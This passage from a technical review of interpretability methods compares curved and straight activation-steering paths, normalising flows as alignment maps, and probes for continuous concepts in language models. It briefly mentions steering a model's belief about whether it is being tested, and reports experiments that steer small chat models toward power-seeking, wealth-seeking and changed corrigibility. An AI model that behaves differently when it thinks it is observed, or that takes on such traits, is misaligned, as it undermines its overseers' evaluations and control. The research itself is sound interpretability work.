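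This should make no difference for two of the four tasks, weekdays and letters. The 64 components hold all the variation among the 49 weekday prompts, and likewise among the 48 letter prompts. If the test prompts come from those same sets, as the description of the experiment implies, every prompt has the same remainder as every centroid, so replacing the 64 components is the same edit as replacing everything. In that case, unequal replacement can't explain the energy ratios of 2.7 for weekdays and 2.9 for letters.

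Months and ages are different, with 84 and 909 prompts respectively, and it isn't clear which path the inequality favours for them. The base prompt's remainder might preserve details that keep the output coherent, or it might contain a second copy of the base prompt's answer and pull the output away from the behaviour curve.

Oozeer and colleagues compare the two kinds of path on more equal terms. They ran both on the same four tasks, as baselines for their own method, and confined both to 64 principal components. The two paths share their end points, so the table has one column for how often the target was the most likely token at the end.

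| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, spline | Steps with an answer token on top (line, spline) | Target on top at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 4%, 5% | 29% |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 13%, 18% | 100% |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 79%, 81% | 42% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 41%, 48% | 100% |

The two papers' energies seem to be on different scales, so only comparisons within each paper are meaningful. In this paper, the spline's advantage over the straight line is mostly gone. Its energy is 11% lower for letters, the same for weekdays, 3% higher for months and 10% higher for ages.

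The shape of the path may still matter, because the edits often failed to control the output, and two paths that both fail will score alike. For weekdays, at about 95% of the steps the most likely token was not a day, and the target day was the most likely token at the end for only 29% of the pairs. Months and ages are a fairer test because the target was always the most likely token at the end, but its probability was still only about 13% or 14%.

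The difference in prompts may explain these failures. With paraphrases, Oozeer and colleagues had 1,029 weekday prompts, and 64 components can't capture all the variation among them. The edit therefore left part of each base prompt's activation in place, and that part may have counteracted the edit. Oozeer and colleagues also blame the restriction to 64 components. They aren't fully consistent about the set-up, though. They name the instruction-tuned version of Llama in one place and the base version in another, and one of their tables lists the straight path as using all 4,096 dimensions.

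The ordered transitions held up better than the energy advantage. Oozeer and colleagues measured the share of values between start and end that became the most likely token at some step along the spline. It was 95% for ages, 82% for months, 59% for letters and 37% for weekdays. They also found that the outputs along the spline for ages covered a total Hellinger distance of 8.1, compared with 0.54 for the straight line, and interpreted this as the spline overshooting. It seems more likely that the distance is large because the path goes through every age in between. Two ages picked at random from 91 are on average about 31 years apart, so the outputs move a modest 0.26 or so per year.

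Together, the two studies support the claim that moving along the spline takes the model through the values in order, at least for ages and months. The claim that the outputs along the spline are about three times closer to natural ones is based on Wurgaft and colleagues' own prompts, and nobody has yet shown it for a varied set of prompts with equal replacement on both paths.

### What the design makes easy

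Even with equal replacement, the straight line is a weak baseline because it goes directly from start to end, while the spline passes through the centroid of every value in between. Comparing the spline with a chain of straight segments through the same centroids would separate the benefit of passing through them from the benefit of a smooth curve, but Wurgaft and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their results therefore don't show that the path has to bend smoothly, since passing through the centroids could be enough.

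Layer 28 is a sensible choice for fitting a curve, but it also makes the match between the two curves less surprising, because it is near the end of a 32-layer model. After the final layer, a fixed linear map and a softmax turn the last token's activation into probabilities, so similar activations tend to have similar outputs. For the same reason, some match is to be expected a few layers earlier. The circle experiments of Engels and colleagues are stronger on this point, because the edits to Mistral 7B were at layers 5 to 8.

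In all four addition tasks, the concept is also the answer. The curve of weekday activations and the curve of weekday outputs describe the same seven words, so a model about to say "Wednesday" or "Thursday" will have the same neighbouring days on both curves. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this and name concepts that the output would reflect less directly, such as refusal, flattery and persuasion. They also point out that they steered only the next token, and only the final answer. It would be more useful to steer an intermediate quantity that later layers have to use, such as the carried 1 in an addition. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a separate project already under way when Goodfire's papers appeared, suggests a model's belief about whether it is being tested as another candidate.

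### Replications

No independent group seems to have repeated the whole study. Oozeer and colleagues come closest, since their baselines cover the forward experiment on all four addition tasks, but they did not repeat the original reverse search.

A smaller replication used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and covered only the weekday curves. The days formed a loop in calendar order, both in the activations from layer 20 of 26 and in the output probabilities. The replication did not include steering, so it confirms that both loops exist in a second model but does not test whether one controls the other.

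Its measurements also show that a correlation of distances can hide differences in how the days are spaced. The gaps between neighbouring days ranged from 5% to 25% of the loop along the activation curve, and from 10% to 18% along the behaviour curve. The two sets of gaps correlate at only 0.47, but the distances between all 21 pairs of days, calculated from the same gaps by taking the shorter way around the loop, correlate at 0.83.

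## Normalising flows and other invertible networks

A normalising flow is a neural network that converts an activation into an equally long list of numbers, and its inverse recovers the activation exactly. It therefore gives coordinates to every activation, whereas a spline gives them only to points on its curve, so the experimenter needs a separate rule for the rest. This makes flows natural candidates for alignment maps, the invertible functions that match activations to the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. But a very flexible map can produce a high interchange-intervention accuracy even when the model being studied doesn't implement the algorithm.

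### Coupling layers

A flow is a stack of simple invertible layers, usually coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and shifts b by an amount that depends on a:

a′ = a, b′ = b + f(a)

The inverse computes the same shift from a′ and subtracts it:

a = a′, b = b′ − f(a′)

The function f can be any neural network. *Generative Models* (2026) emphasises that f itself doesn't have to be invertible. The next layer keeps b and shifts a, so after a few layers every output can depend on every input.

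An affine coupling layer also stretches b:

b′ = b · exp(s(a)) + t(a)

The exponential is never zero, so the inverse can always divide by it. Draxler proves in a doctoral thesis that well-conditioned affine coupling flows, which stack these layers, are universal, meaning roughly that they can approximate any target distribution as closely as desired.

*VINA* (2026) compares coupling layers with invertible residual networks, which add an update g(h) to the whole vector h. These networks are invertible if g's output always changes by less than its input. Unlike coupling layers, they don't need a fixed split of the vector into two parts, but they are slower to invert.

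### Straightening a parabola

The map (x, y) → (x, y − x²) is a single coupling layer with f(x) = −x². It sends every point on the parabola y = x² to the horizontal axis. For example, (0, 0) stays at (0, 0) and (2, 4) goes to (2, 0). The midpoint of these two images is (1, 0), which decodes to (1, 1), a point on the parabola. The midpoint of the original points is (1, 2), which lies above the parabola.

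The map also handles points off the parabola. Suppose the base activation is (1, 1.2), which is 0.2 above the parabola, and the source is (2, 4). The map sends the base to (1, 0.2). Replacing the first coordinate with the source's gives (2, 0.2), which decodes to (2, 4.2), again 0.2 above the parabola. There is no remainder to add back, because the second coordinate already holds the distance from the parabola. Swapping x without the map would give (2, 1.2), which is 2.8 below the parabola.

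Straightening the curve doesn't determine how fast a path moves along it. If the first coordinate were x + x³ instead of x, the map would still flatten the parabola, but the midpoint would decode to about (1.52, 2.30). Two flows can therefore flatten the same curve but give different midpoints.

### Fitting the density of activations

One way to train a flow is to fit the distribution of the activations, without labels or a hypothesis about the algorithm. The experimenter chooses a simple distribution q for the coordinates, usually a standard Gaussian, and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of any activation h:

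log p(h) = log q(f(h)) + log |det J(h)|

Here f is the whole flow and J(h) is the matrix of its partial derivatives at h. The determinant measures how much the flow stretches volume near h. A determinant of this size is generally slow to compute, but the matrix for a coupling layer is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. For a layer that only shifts, the product is 1. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) lists this exact likelihood and exact sampling as the two defining operations of a flow. Training adjusts f to raise the average log p(h) over the recorded activations.

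Suppose x follows a standard Gaussian and the activations scatter around the parabola y = x² with a vertical standard deviation of 0.1. The map (x, 10(y − x²)) turns them into a standard Gaussian cloud. Its Jacobian determinant is 10, so the density at an activation is 10 times the Gaussian density at the mapped point. This gives 0.97 at (1, 1), which is on the parabola, and about 2 × 10⁻²² at (1, 2), which is ten standard deviations above it. The density from a flow trained to produce such a map therefore measures how natural an edited activation is, which Wurgaft and colleagues had no way to measure for their splines.

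If every activation lay exactly on the parabola, the factor of 10 could grow without limit, and so could the likelihood. The same problem arises with the 49 weekday prompts, because their activations don't vary in most directions. Density training therefore needs many activations, fewer dimensions or some added noise.

Density training also doesn't place a concept in any particular coordinate. A standard Gaussian is rotationally symmetric, so rotating all the coordinates leaves the likelihood unchanged. The flow returns as many coordinates as the activation had entries, and the experimenter still has to find the few that matter. Some flows order their coordinates by how much of the entropy each explains. This makes it easier to keep only a few, but as with PCA, the order needn't reflect the coordinates' effect on the model's output.

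### Training on interchange interventions

The other way to train the map is to use it in place of the rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS). This solves the problem of choosing coordinates, because training moves the variable into the coordinates the experimenter picked.

However, nothing in this procedure keeps the decoded activations close to natural ones, because the loss depends only on the network's output after a swap. Invertibility guarantees that an unedited activation is recovered exactly, but not that a new combination of coordinates will decode to something close to a natural activation.

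### Circles and flows

A flow is continuous in both directions, so it can bend and stretch a circle but can't cut it open into a line segment. A single coordinate can't record the position on the circle, because it changes continuously and has to return to its starting value after a full turn, so it takes the same value at different points. The weekday circle therefore needs at least two of the flow's coordinates.

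In two or more dimensions, a continuous invertible map can move any seven distinct points to any seven others, so a flow could place the weekday centroids on a line from Monday to Sunday. Swapping one day for another would then mean changing only one coordinate. But a straight path from Sunday to Monday would pass back through every other day, even though the two are neighbours on the circle.

A flow trained on density can partly avoid the empty middle of a ring. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a ring, with radii that have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. One way to map them to a Gaussian cloud is to keep each activation's angle and match the radii by rank, so that the activation with the median radius goes to the median distance from the cloud's centre. This map shrinks the empty middle of the ring to a tiny spot.

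A straight path through the cloud from Monday to Thursday, starting and ending at the median distance of 1.18, has its midpoint 0.26 from the centre. Only 3.4% of the cloud is closer, so the midpoint decodes to the radius that 3.4% of activations fall below, which is 0.91. The midpoint of the straight path through the original activations has a radius of 0.22. The flow's path stays near the ring for every pair of weekdays because no two of the seven are exactly opposite. On an evenly spaced ring of months, January and July would be opposite, so the path between them would still cross the centre, though only briefly. Other maps fit the same density equally well, so a trained flow may learn a different one.

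### Flows for language models

Recent work on language models uses flows mostly for steering. *UniSteer* (2026) presents a model trained by flow matching, which learns a velocity field that gradually turns random noise into an activation. The model is trained on residual-stream activations paired with plain-language descriptions, so a description determines which activations it produces. It steers by flow inversion, which usually means running an activation back towards noise and then forwards again under a new description.

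*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) starts from the activation instead of from noise. A description c of the desired concept and a learned velocity v determine how the activation moves:

dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

After a fixed time, the result replaces the original activation. A constant v would just add a fixed steering vector, but with a learned v the change can depend on the activation and differ between token positions. Both methods use the flow to change the text a model generates, so even very good steering wouldn't show that particular coordinates hold a variable of an algorithm.

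*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a network closer to the flows above. It has ten blocks, each with an affine coupling layer, a layer that reorders the entries and a layer that rescales them. But it acts on the compressed vectors of a language autoencoder rather than the residual stream of an ordinary language model.

Goodfire's causalab library for causal experiments could also accommodate flows, since its README, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a featurizer as invertible. A copy from March 2026 lists five approaches, none of which is a flow: the full activation, DAS, PCA, sparse autoencoders, and a method that learns which neurons, components or features to swap. Wurgaft and colleagues link to a separate branch of the library for their steering experiments. That branch or a later version could contain a flow, although the curves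 they describe are splines.

### A perfect alignment for any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if nothing limits the alignment map, a perfect score is almost no evidence. Their theorem concerns any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. It states that some alignment map makes every interchange intervention on the network give the output that the algorithm predicts, under five conditions:

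1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finite strings of text are countable.
2. Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
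5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map directly, as the addition example from the start of the report illustrates. The base is "17+25=", the source is "30+47=", and the hypothesis is that the first coordinate holds the carried 1.

1. Give every activation a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the entire input. The base could get (0.1725, 0.1725) and the source (0.3047, 0.3047).
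2. Swap the first coordinate. The result, (0.3047, 0.1725), isn't the code of any input, so the proof can choose which activation it decodes to.
3. The mixed code identifies both inputs and therefore determines the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, which is 32. Choose an activation from which the network outputs 32.

The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Because the network is continuous, activations very close to it also produce 32, so uncountably many activations do. There are only countably many inputs and swaps, so an unused activation is always available. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer, then extends the map to the rest of activation space.

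A different map would make the opposite hypothesis, that the first coordinate holds the whole sum, look just as good. That map could decode the same mixed code to an activation from which the network outputs 77. Both hypotheses would score 100% on the same network, because in each case the decoder performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

Unlike a flow, the map in the proof need not be continuous. But requiring continuity wouldn't help on a finite set of test pairs, because a continuous invertible map can also move finitely many points wherever the construction needs them.

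Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the theorem's second condition with probability 1, assuming that weights and activations have unlimited precision. Training could break this condition, because some layers can discard information. The third condition can fail in language models whose final layer can't make every token the most likely one, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice. They also describe the theorem's map as an extreme form of overfitting, so the theorem doesn't establish that training would find such a map.

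### Random networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues used RevNets, reversible networks made of additive coupling layers, to see what training actually finds. They trained the RevNets only on interchange interventions and measured accuracy on new pairs.

The first task was the hierarchical equality task from the DAS experiments, in which a network compares two pairs of items. Here the items are vectors, and the network has three layers of 16 units. Under the hypothesis that the network computes the equality of one or both pairs, rotations had much lower accuracy in the third layer than in earlier layers. A ten-layer RevNet had close to perfect accuracy in every layer, so whether a researcher concludes that the third layer represents those equalities could depend on the choice of map.

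The RevNets didn't fit every algorithm, however. For an algorithm that simply copies the first vector before computing the answer, accuracy stayed around 50%, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason:

- With 1,000 training pairs, a RevNet scored over 99% on those same pairs. With 1,280,000, it didn't exceed 55% even on the training set.
- No two of 1,280,000 random inputs had the same activation, in any of ten repetitions. The information about the first vector therefore seems to be present.
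- In the third layer, the closest activations that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest that disagreed were 0.015 apart. A map would have to magnify very small differences to recover the first vector.

They conclude that the RevNet was probably too small for the complicated function it needed. So although a powerful map can make some wrong hypotheses look right, a map of fixed size can still reject others.

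The results for untrained networks with random weights were more worrying. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy in the first layer for the hypothesis that the network computes both equalities. This was the best of five runs, with 8 of the 16 coordinates assigned to each equality.

The second task was indirect object identification. A prompt introduces two people and ends just before the name of the one who receives something, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters by editing the middle layer.

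Models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy with randomly initialised weights. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they can't solve the task. They can still score 100% because the metric counts only the outputs after a swap. The RevNet can learn to decode each mixed set of coordinates to an activation that produces the right name. This only requires the random network to turn activations into outputs in a fixed way.

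For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues also varied the complexity of the map during training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | Interchange-intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout training, including at random initialisation |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
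| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The trained model therefore needs a much simpler map than the random one. The equality network showed the same trend, with simpler maps gradually improving as it trained. This suggests that how complex a map must be is more informative than the highest score any map can reach.

But training doesn't always make alignment easier. The two smallest Pythia models never learned the task, and their fully trained versions aligned less well than their randomly initialised versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the RevNet to extract.

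### Restricting the map

Limiting the map to rotations would exclude the deep RevNets that succeed on random networks. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitively appealing but say they can't justify it formally. The Pythia results give it some support, since the accuracy of rotations roughly follows the model's own performance. In some cases, though, a rotation scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

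Banning nonlinear maps would also exclude some real structure. If the weekdays lie on a cone, as Engels and colleagues suggested, a rotation can find the plane that contains the day and the intensity, but swapping the plane's coordinates changes both at once. Changing only the day requires a nonlinear map.

Sutter and colleagues report accuracy for maps of several sizes, which avoids committing to a single limit but doesn't settle how much complexity is too much. They point out that researchers had the same argument about probes. Those researchers proposed, among other things, controlling for what a probe can memorise and measuring how accuracy rises with complexity, but they didn't reach agreement.

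Another response is to require the map to generalise further than in the usual test on new pairs, which the RevNets passed even on random networks. Sutter and colleagues tried a stricter version of the names task, with entirely different names for training and testing. The map had low accuracy on the new names, apparently because it had learned how to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable. This is the most direct evidence that a demanding test can expose a spurious alignment. To be useful, the test must also accept good alignments, so a map for a network that really uses the variable should succeed on new names.

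A third possibility is to fit a flow to the density of natural activations and then freeze it. The experimenter would use the hypothesised algorithm only to choose which coordinates to swap, perhaps after a rotation. The theorem's proof depends on using the answer the algorithm requires to choose what each mixed code decodes to. A frozen flow would leave much less freedom to do that, because its training doesn't use the algorithm or the network's outputs.

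Such a flow might also keep swaps close to natural activations. If its coordinates are independent, combining some from the base with some from the source gives a result as typical as any other. In the weekday example, taking the day from a Thursday activation and the yes-or-no fact from a Monday activation gives one of the fourteen natural activations. This would not work for variables that always change together, such as the day and whether it is a weekend, because changing only one creates a combination that no input produces.

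Freezing the flow would still leave the rotation adjustable. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters, and after a nonlinear flow it could select directions that no rotation of the original activations would find. Sutter and colleagues tested maps of different complexity and generalisation to new names, but not this approach. *UniSteer* fits a flow to natural activations but uses it for steering, so it doesn't test this either. A direct test would fit a flow to the activations of a randomly initialised Pythia model, freeze the flow, and check whether accuracy on the names task still reaches 100%.

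## Curved featurizers that need fewer labels

A flow can fit a curve without any labels, but its coordinates have no particular meaning, whereas a labelled spline has a meaningful coordinate only because the analyst supplies it. Several recent methods fall between these two. They all let a concept take up more than one direction, but they need different things from the analyst: a value for every prompt, two contrasting classes, a list of possible answers, or nothing until someone has to interpret the result.

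### Encoders trained on distances

Oozeer and colleagues train an encoder φ so that the straight-line distance between two codes matches a chosen target distance d between the prompts. For prompts i and j, the loss is

(|φ(hᵢ) − φ(hⱼ)| − dᵢⱼ)² × e^(−0.1dᵢⱼ)

The exponential gives nearby pairs slightly more weight. They tried two target distances:

- **PHATE distance** compares activations. PHATE, a method from biology for visualising data, links each activation to its nearest neighbours (15 here) and follows a random walk along the links for a fixed number of steps. This gives each activation a list of probabilities for where the walk ends. The distance between two activations is the straight-line distance between the logarithms of their lists. A walk from Monday to Thursday has to pass through the activations in between, so PHATE measures distance along the data instead of across gaps.
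- **Hellinger distance** compares the model's outputs, restricted to the task's possible answers and "other". Two activations are close if they lead to similar answers, however different the activations themselves are.

The trained encoder provides a new way to measure length in activation space. Let J be the matrix of φ's partial derivatives at an activation h. A small step Δ from h changes the code by about JΔ, and its new length is

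√(Δᵀ(JᵀJ + εI)Δ) = √(|JΔ|² + ε|Δ|²)

Under the metric JᵀJ + εI, a step is long if it changes the code a lot. The small constant ε adds a little length to every step, because otherwise a path could move any distance in the thousands of directions that don't affect the code without getting longer. To find a steering path, Oozeer and colleagues fix its ends at the two centroids, place the points in between on a straight line, and move those points until the path is as short as possible under this metric.

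Suppose the encoder for the weekday example returns only an activation's direction from the centre of the circle, and only this direction affects the predicted day. When ε is small, the shortest path from Monday to Thursday moves through the days at a steady rate but cuts inwards. Its midpoint is 0.49 from the centre, compared with 0.22 for the straight line and 0.998 for the spline. Moving inwards doesn't change the code, so it adds almost no length.

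Oozeer and colleagues claim that their metric penalizes leaving the manifold, but their description of the encoder implies the opposite. They say the encoder compresses directions that lead off the manifold, which makes steps in those directions shorter. A path can therefore produce natural outputs from unnatural activations, which is a weakness of the method if the goal is to stay near natural activations.

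They tested the method on the same four addition tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues used. The table compares the output-trained encoder with the better of the straight line and the spline. "Energy" means naturalness energy, and lower is better.

| Task | Energy, better baseline | Energy, encoder | Steps with an answer token on top, encoder | Target on top at the end, encoder | Target's final probability (baselines, encoder) |
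|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 100% | 76% | 0.05, 0.20 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.0456 | 100% | 100% | 0.13, 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 99% | 48% | 0.06, 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.5308 | 100% | 100% | 0.14, 0.79 |

At 99% or more of the steps, the most likely token was one of the task's answers, though not necessarily the target. The energy was 12 times lower than the better baseline's for weekdays and 2.4 times lower for months, but 1.5 times higher for letters and 2.8 times higher for ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the baselines look natural on the larger tasks because they hardly move the model. This doesn't fit the ages task well, because the spline took the model through 95% of the intermediate ages, while the encoder's path took it through only 14%.

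The comparison is also uneven, because the output-trained encoder replaces the whole 4,096-dimensional activation, whereas the baselines replace only 64 principal components. This must explain the whole difference at the end of the path, since every method ends at the target's centroid. A straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would have the same final probabilities as the encoder.

The PHATE encoders arranged the weekdays and months in loops without using labels, but they used 64 components, and their steering results were almost identical to the straight line's. Encoders that Oozeer and colleagues trained on output distances, also with 64 components, failed in the same way on the weekday task, so these results don't show that outputs are a better training target than activations.

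In another test, Oozeer and colleagues replaced the encoder with the model's remaining layers, which give the exact effect of each step on the output. (Elsewhere in the paper, they say they didn't implement this.) For weekdays, the two versions' paths differed by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between the end points. Oozeer and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoder is a good substitute, and it takes about 30 seconds per path instead of three minutes. But both searches start from the same straight line, so they would also agree if neither moved far from it. Running the straight line in all 4,096 dimensions would settle whether that happened and how much of the energy improvement comes from the metric. The paper lists that control as future work.

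The output-trained encoder needs a list of possible answers and the model's output for each training prompt, but it doesn't need the prompts to be labelled or the answers to be ordered. The experiments still used labelled centroids as the endpoints of the paths.

### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe needs the concept's value for every example, such as the year a song came out, but it learns the shape of the curve from the activations. It treats an activation as a sum c(z) + η, where c(z) depends on the concept's value z and η depends on everything else, and it assumes that z and η vary independently.

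An ordinary linear probe for dates would try to predict the year. The Manifold Probe also learns which functions of the year are easiest to predict:

1. Find a function f₁(z) and a linear readout w₁·h + b₁ that agree as closely as possible across the examples. The function must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, since otherwise a constant would fit perfectly. Penalties on sharp bends in f₁ and on large entries in w₁ limit overfitting.
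2. Find f₂ in the same way, but require it to be uncorrelated with f₁, and continue for as many functions as needed.
3. For each function fₖ, find the direction uₖ in activation space along which the activations change with it, using another regression.
4. Combine them into the curve c(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Each function is a spline in z, but the method doesn't need centroids. In the weekday example, it would find multiples of the cosine and sine of the day's angle, and combining these with their directions would recover the circle. The unrelated yes-or-no fact would average out.

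Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Half of each data set was reserved for testing. The most readable function of time was almost the year itself, so an ordinary probe would have found it too. The others contained more detail. After the functions were rotated to make them easier to interpret, five roughly separated the decades, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test data at layer 16. Many of the functions of location picked out individual states, and the most readable one had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude.

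To test whether the model uses the time curve, Modell changed the activation at the last token of a title and asked when the work came out. The edit was

h_new = h + αc(z)

for a target year z, with a three-dimensional curve and α = 100. The experiment used 1,400 works, 70 target years and all 32 layers. Success meant that the model answered within two years of the target. The probability of success peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, fell sharply after layer 15, and was no better than without the edit from layer 20 onwards. The edits rarely stopped the model from answering with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

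This is good evidence that the directions affect the model's answers, but weaker evidence about the curve. By the definition of c(z), α = 1 would add the average shift for that year, but Modell added 100 times that amount and didn't remove the original year's shift. In the weekday example, the same edit from Monday to Thursday would give almost exactly Thursday's angle, but at 99 times the circle's radius. Modell also didn't compare the curve with a single straight direction for time.

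The probe needs tens of thousands of labelled examples for the largest models. The analyst also has to choose suitable building blocks for the functions, but doesn't have to specify the order of the centroids or how the curve bends.

### Local probes along a curve of beliefs

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a continuous concept, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from such a distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Activations for means from 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of 100, lay along a smooth, curved path.

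They trained a classifier with a separate linear probe for each of nine means, 50 apart, instead of fitting one direction for the mean. Its accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. Probes for neighbouring means were similar, and interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400 approximated the probe for 350 well. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means. Each probe therefore describes a short stretch of the curve, and no single direction works for all of it.

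Sarfati and colleagues then steered last-layer activations from the centroid for a mean of 300 towards the centroid for a mean of 700. Halfway along the straight line between them, the output distribution had a mean of about 500, but its standard deviation was much too large. Along a spline through the centroids, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

The path's curvature alone doesn't explain why the straight line did badly. After the last layer, only a normalisation and a linear map remain, so averaging two activations roughly averages their logits. If two output distributions were exactly normal, with means of 300 and 700 and the same standard deviation, averaging their logits would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. The extra width probably comes from how the model's outputs differ from normal distributions, perhaps in the tails.

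A wide output can also be natural, because ordinary inputs can make the model highly uncertain as it moves from one belief to another. In another experiment, the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The mean of the model's output adjusted quickly, but its spread increased and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. If the aim is to imitate how ordinary inputs change the model's beliefs, a path that keeps the spread fixed may be less natural.

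They also built a curved steering path from the probes. They used the main eigenvectors of the probes' pairwise similarity matrix to place the probes in a few dimensions, then fitted a spline through them. Each point on the spline corresponds to a mean and gives a weighted combination of probes, used as the steering direction for that mean. The method kept the output's standard deviation steady only for means between about 300 and 500. Steering along one fixed probe direction did worse.

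The probes need the true mean of every training sequence, but they don't need centroids. The steering method still needs the means to fit its spline.

### Kernel PCA with two classes

Many concepts that people want to steer, such as power-seeking, have no natural scale. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, need only two sets of activations, from examples with and without a behaviour. Their method uses polynomial kernel PCA, which amounts to adding products of an activation's entries to the activation and then running ordinary PCA. A function called a kernel makes this practical, because it gives the similarities between the extended activations without computing the products themselves:

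k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p, with p = 2 or 3

To steer the model, they encode the current activation, add a multiple of the difference between the two class averages, and decode the result. A straight step in the new coordinates usually becomes a curved one in activation space.

The decoder can only be approximate, because most combinations of coordinates don't correspond to any activation. For example, suppose we extend an activation with a single entry x to (x, x²). The values 0 and 2 become (0, 0) and (2, 4), whose midpoint is (1, 2). No activation maps to (1, 2), because 1² is not 2, so the decoder has to approximate. The closest point that an activation does map to is at x ≈ 1.37. Raval and colleagues add the original remainder back after decoding, but after a large step the remainder may no longer point in the right direction, as in the UMAP example.

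The table gives their results for two small chat models. The first four rows show the largest increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. The other rows show increases in a rating out of 100 given by another language model.

| Behaviour or trait | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi 3.5 mini, curved | Phi 3.5 mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
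| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, linear steering did better in five, and one was a tie. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that curved steering consistently wins. Its clearest gains are on the multiple-choice questions. For open-ended answers from Llama, linear steering was usually better, sometimes by a wide margin.

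Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature, and on artificial data from spheres the advantage grew as the spheres became more curved. Their evidence that real activations are curved is less convincing. They trained autoencoders on the activations and divided the shortest-path distance between two points, measured through the decoder, by the straight-line distance between their codes. They take a ratio other than 1 as a sign of curvature, but a decoder that doubled every length would give a ratio of 2 even if the data were flat.

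### Many small flat regions

A curve looks straight at close range, so a large number of small flat pieces can approximate it. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analysers. Each factor analyser is a Gaussian cloud that spreads mainly in a few directions. It describes an activation as

h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are its main directions, and z gives the position within the region. For every activation, the mixture calculates the probability that each region produced it. Training adjusts the regions to make the recorded activations as likely as possible, without using any labels.

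In the weekday example, seven regions with one direction each could describe every activation exactly, with each region centred on a day and its direction representing the yes-or-no fact. If the directions instead followed the circle, seven short tangents would stay within 11% of the circle's radius from the circle itself.

Copying the coordinate z when moving an activation from one region to another can reverse the fact it encodes, because each region has its own axes with arbitrary signs. For example, the positive direction of an axis might mean yes in Monday's region and no in Thursday's. Adding the difference between the two centres to the activation avoids this, but that is the same centroid swap as before.

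Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region, on 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Others covered broad topics, such as film and book genres, with directions for fantasy, television series and detective stories. Larger shapes appeared as groups of neighbouring regions, such as a group for emotions that included separate regions for happiness and surprise. The mixture doesn't provide a coordinate that runs from one region to the next, so the researchers found these groups afterwards by linking regions with nearby centres.

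They also measured how much of each activation's description people could interpret. The average was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders. These figures are hard to compare because the measure weights each part of the description by its length, and a mixture has only two parts, a centre and an offset. The centre includes whatever all activations have in common, so it could be long enough to dominate the score. The criteria also differed. A language model checked whether each sparse autoencoder feature's existing description fitted the context, while people judged each offset by whether the nearest activations shared a concept.

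Interventions provide better evidence. Different parts of the mixture mattered on two tasks from the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. When the method used only the centres, its score in Gemma for changing which continent the model associates with a city stayed at about 86%, but its score for the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question fell from 80% to 39%. So the region alone seems to be enough for some variables, while others depend on the position within it.

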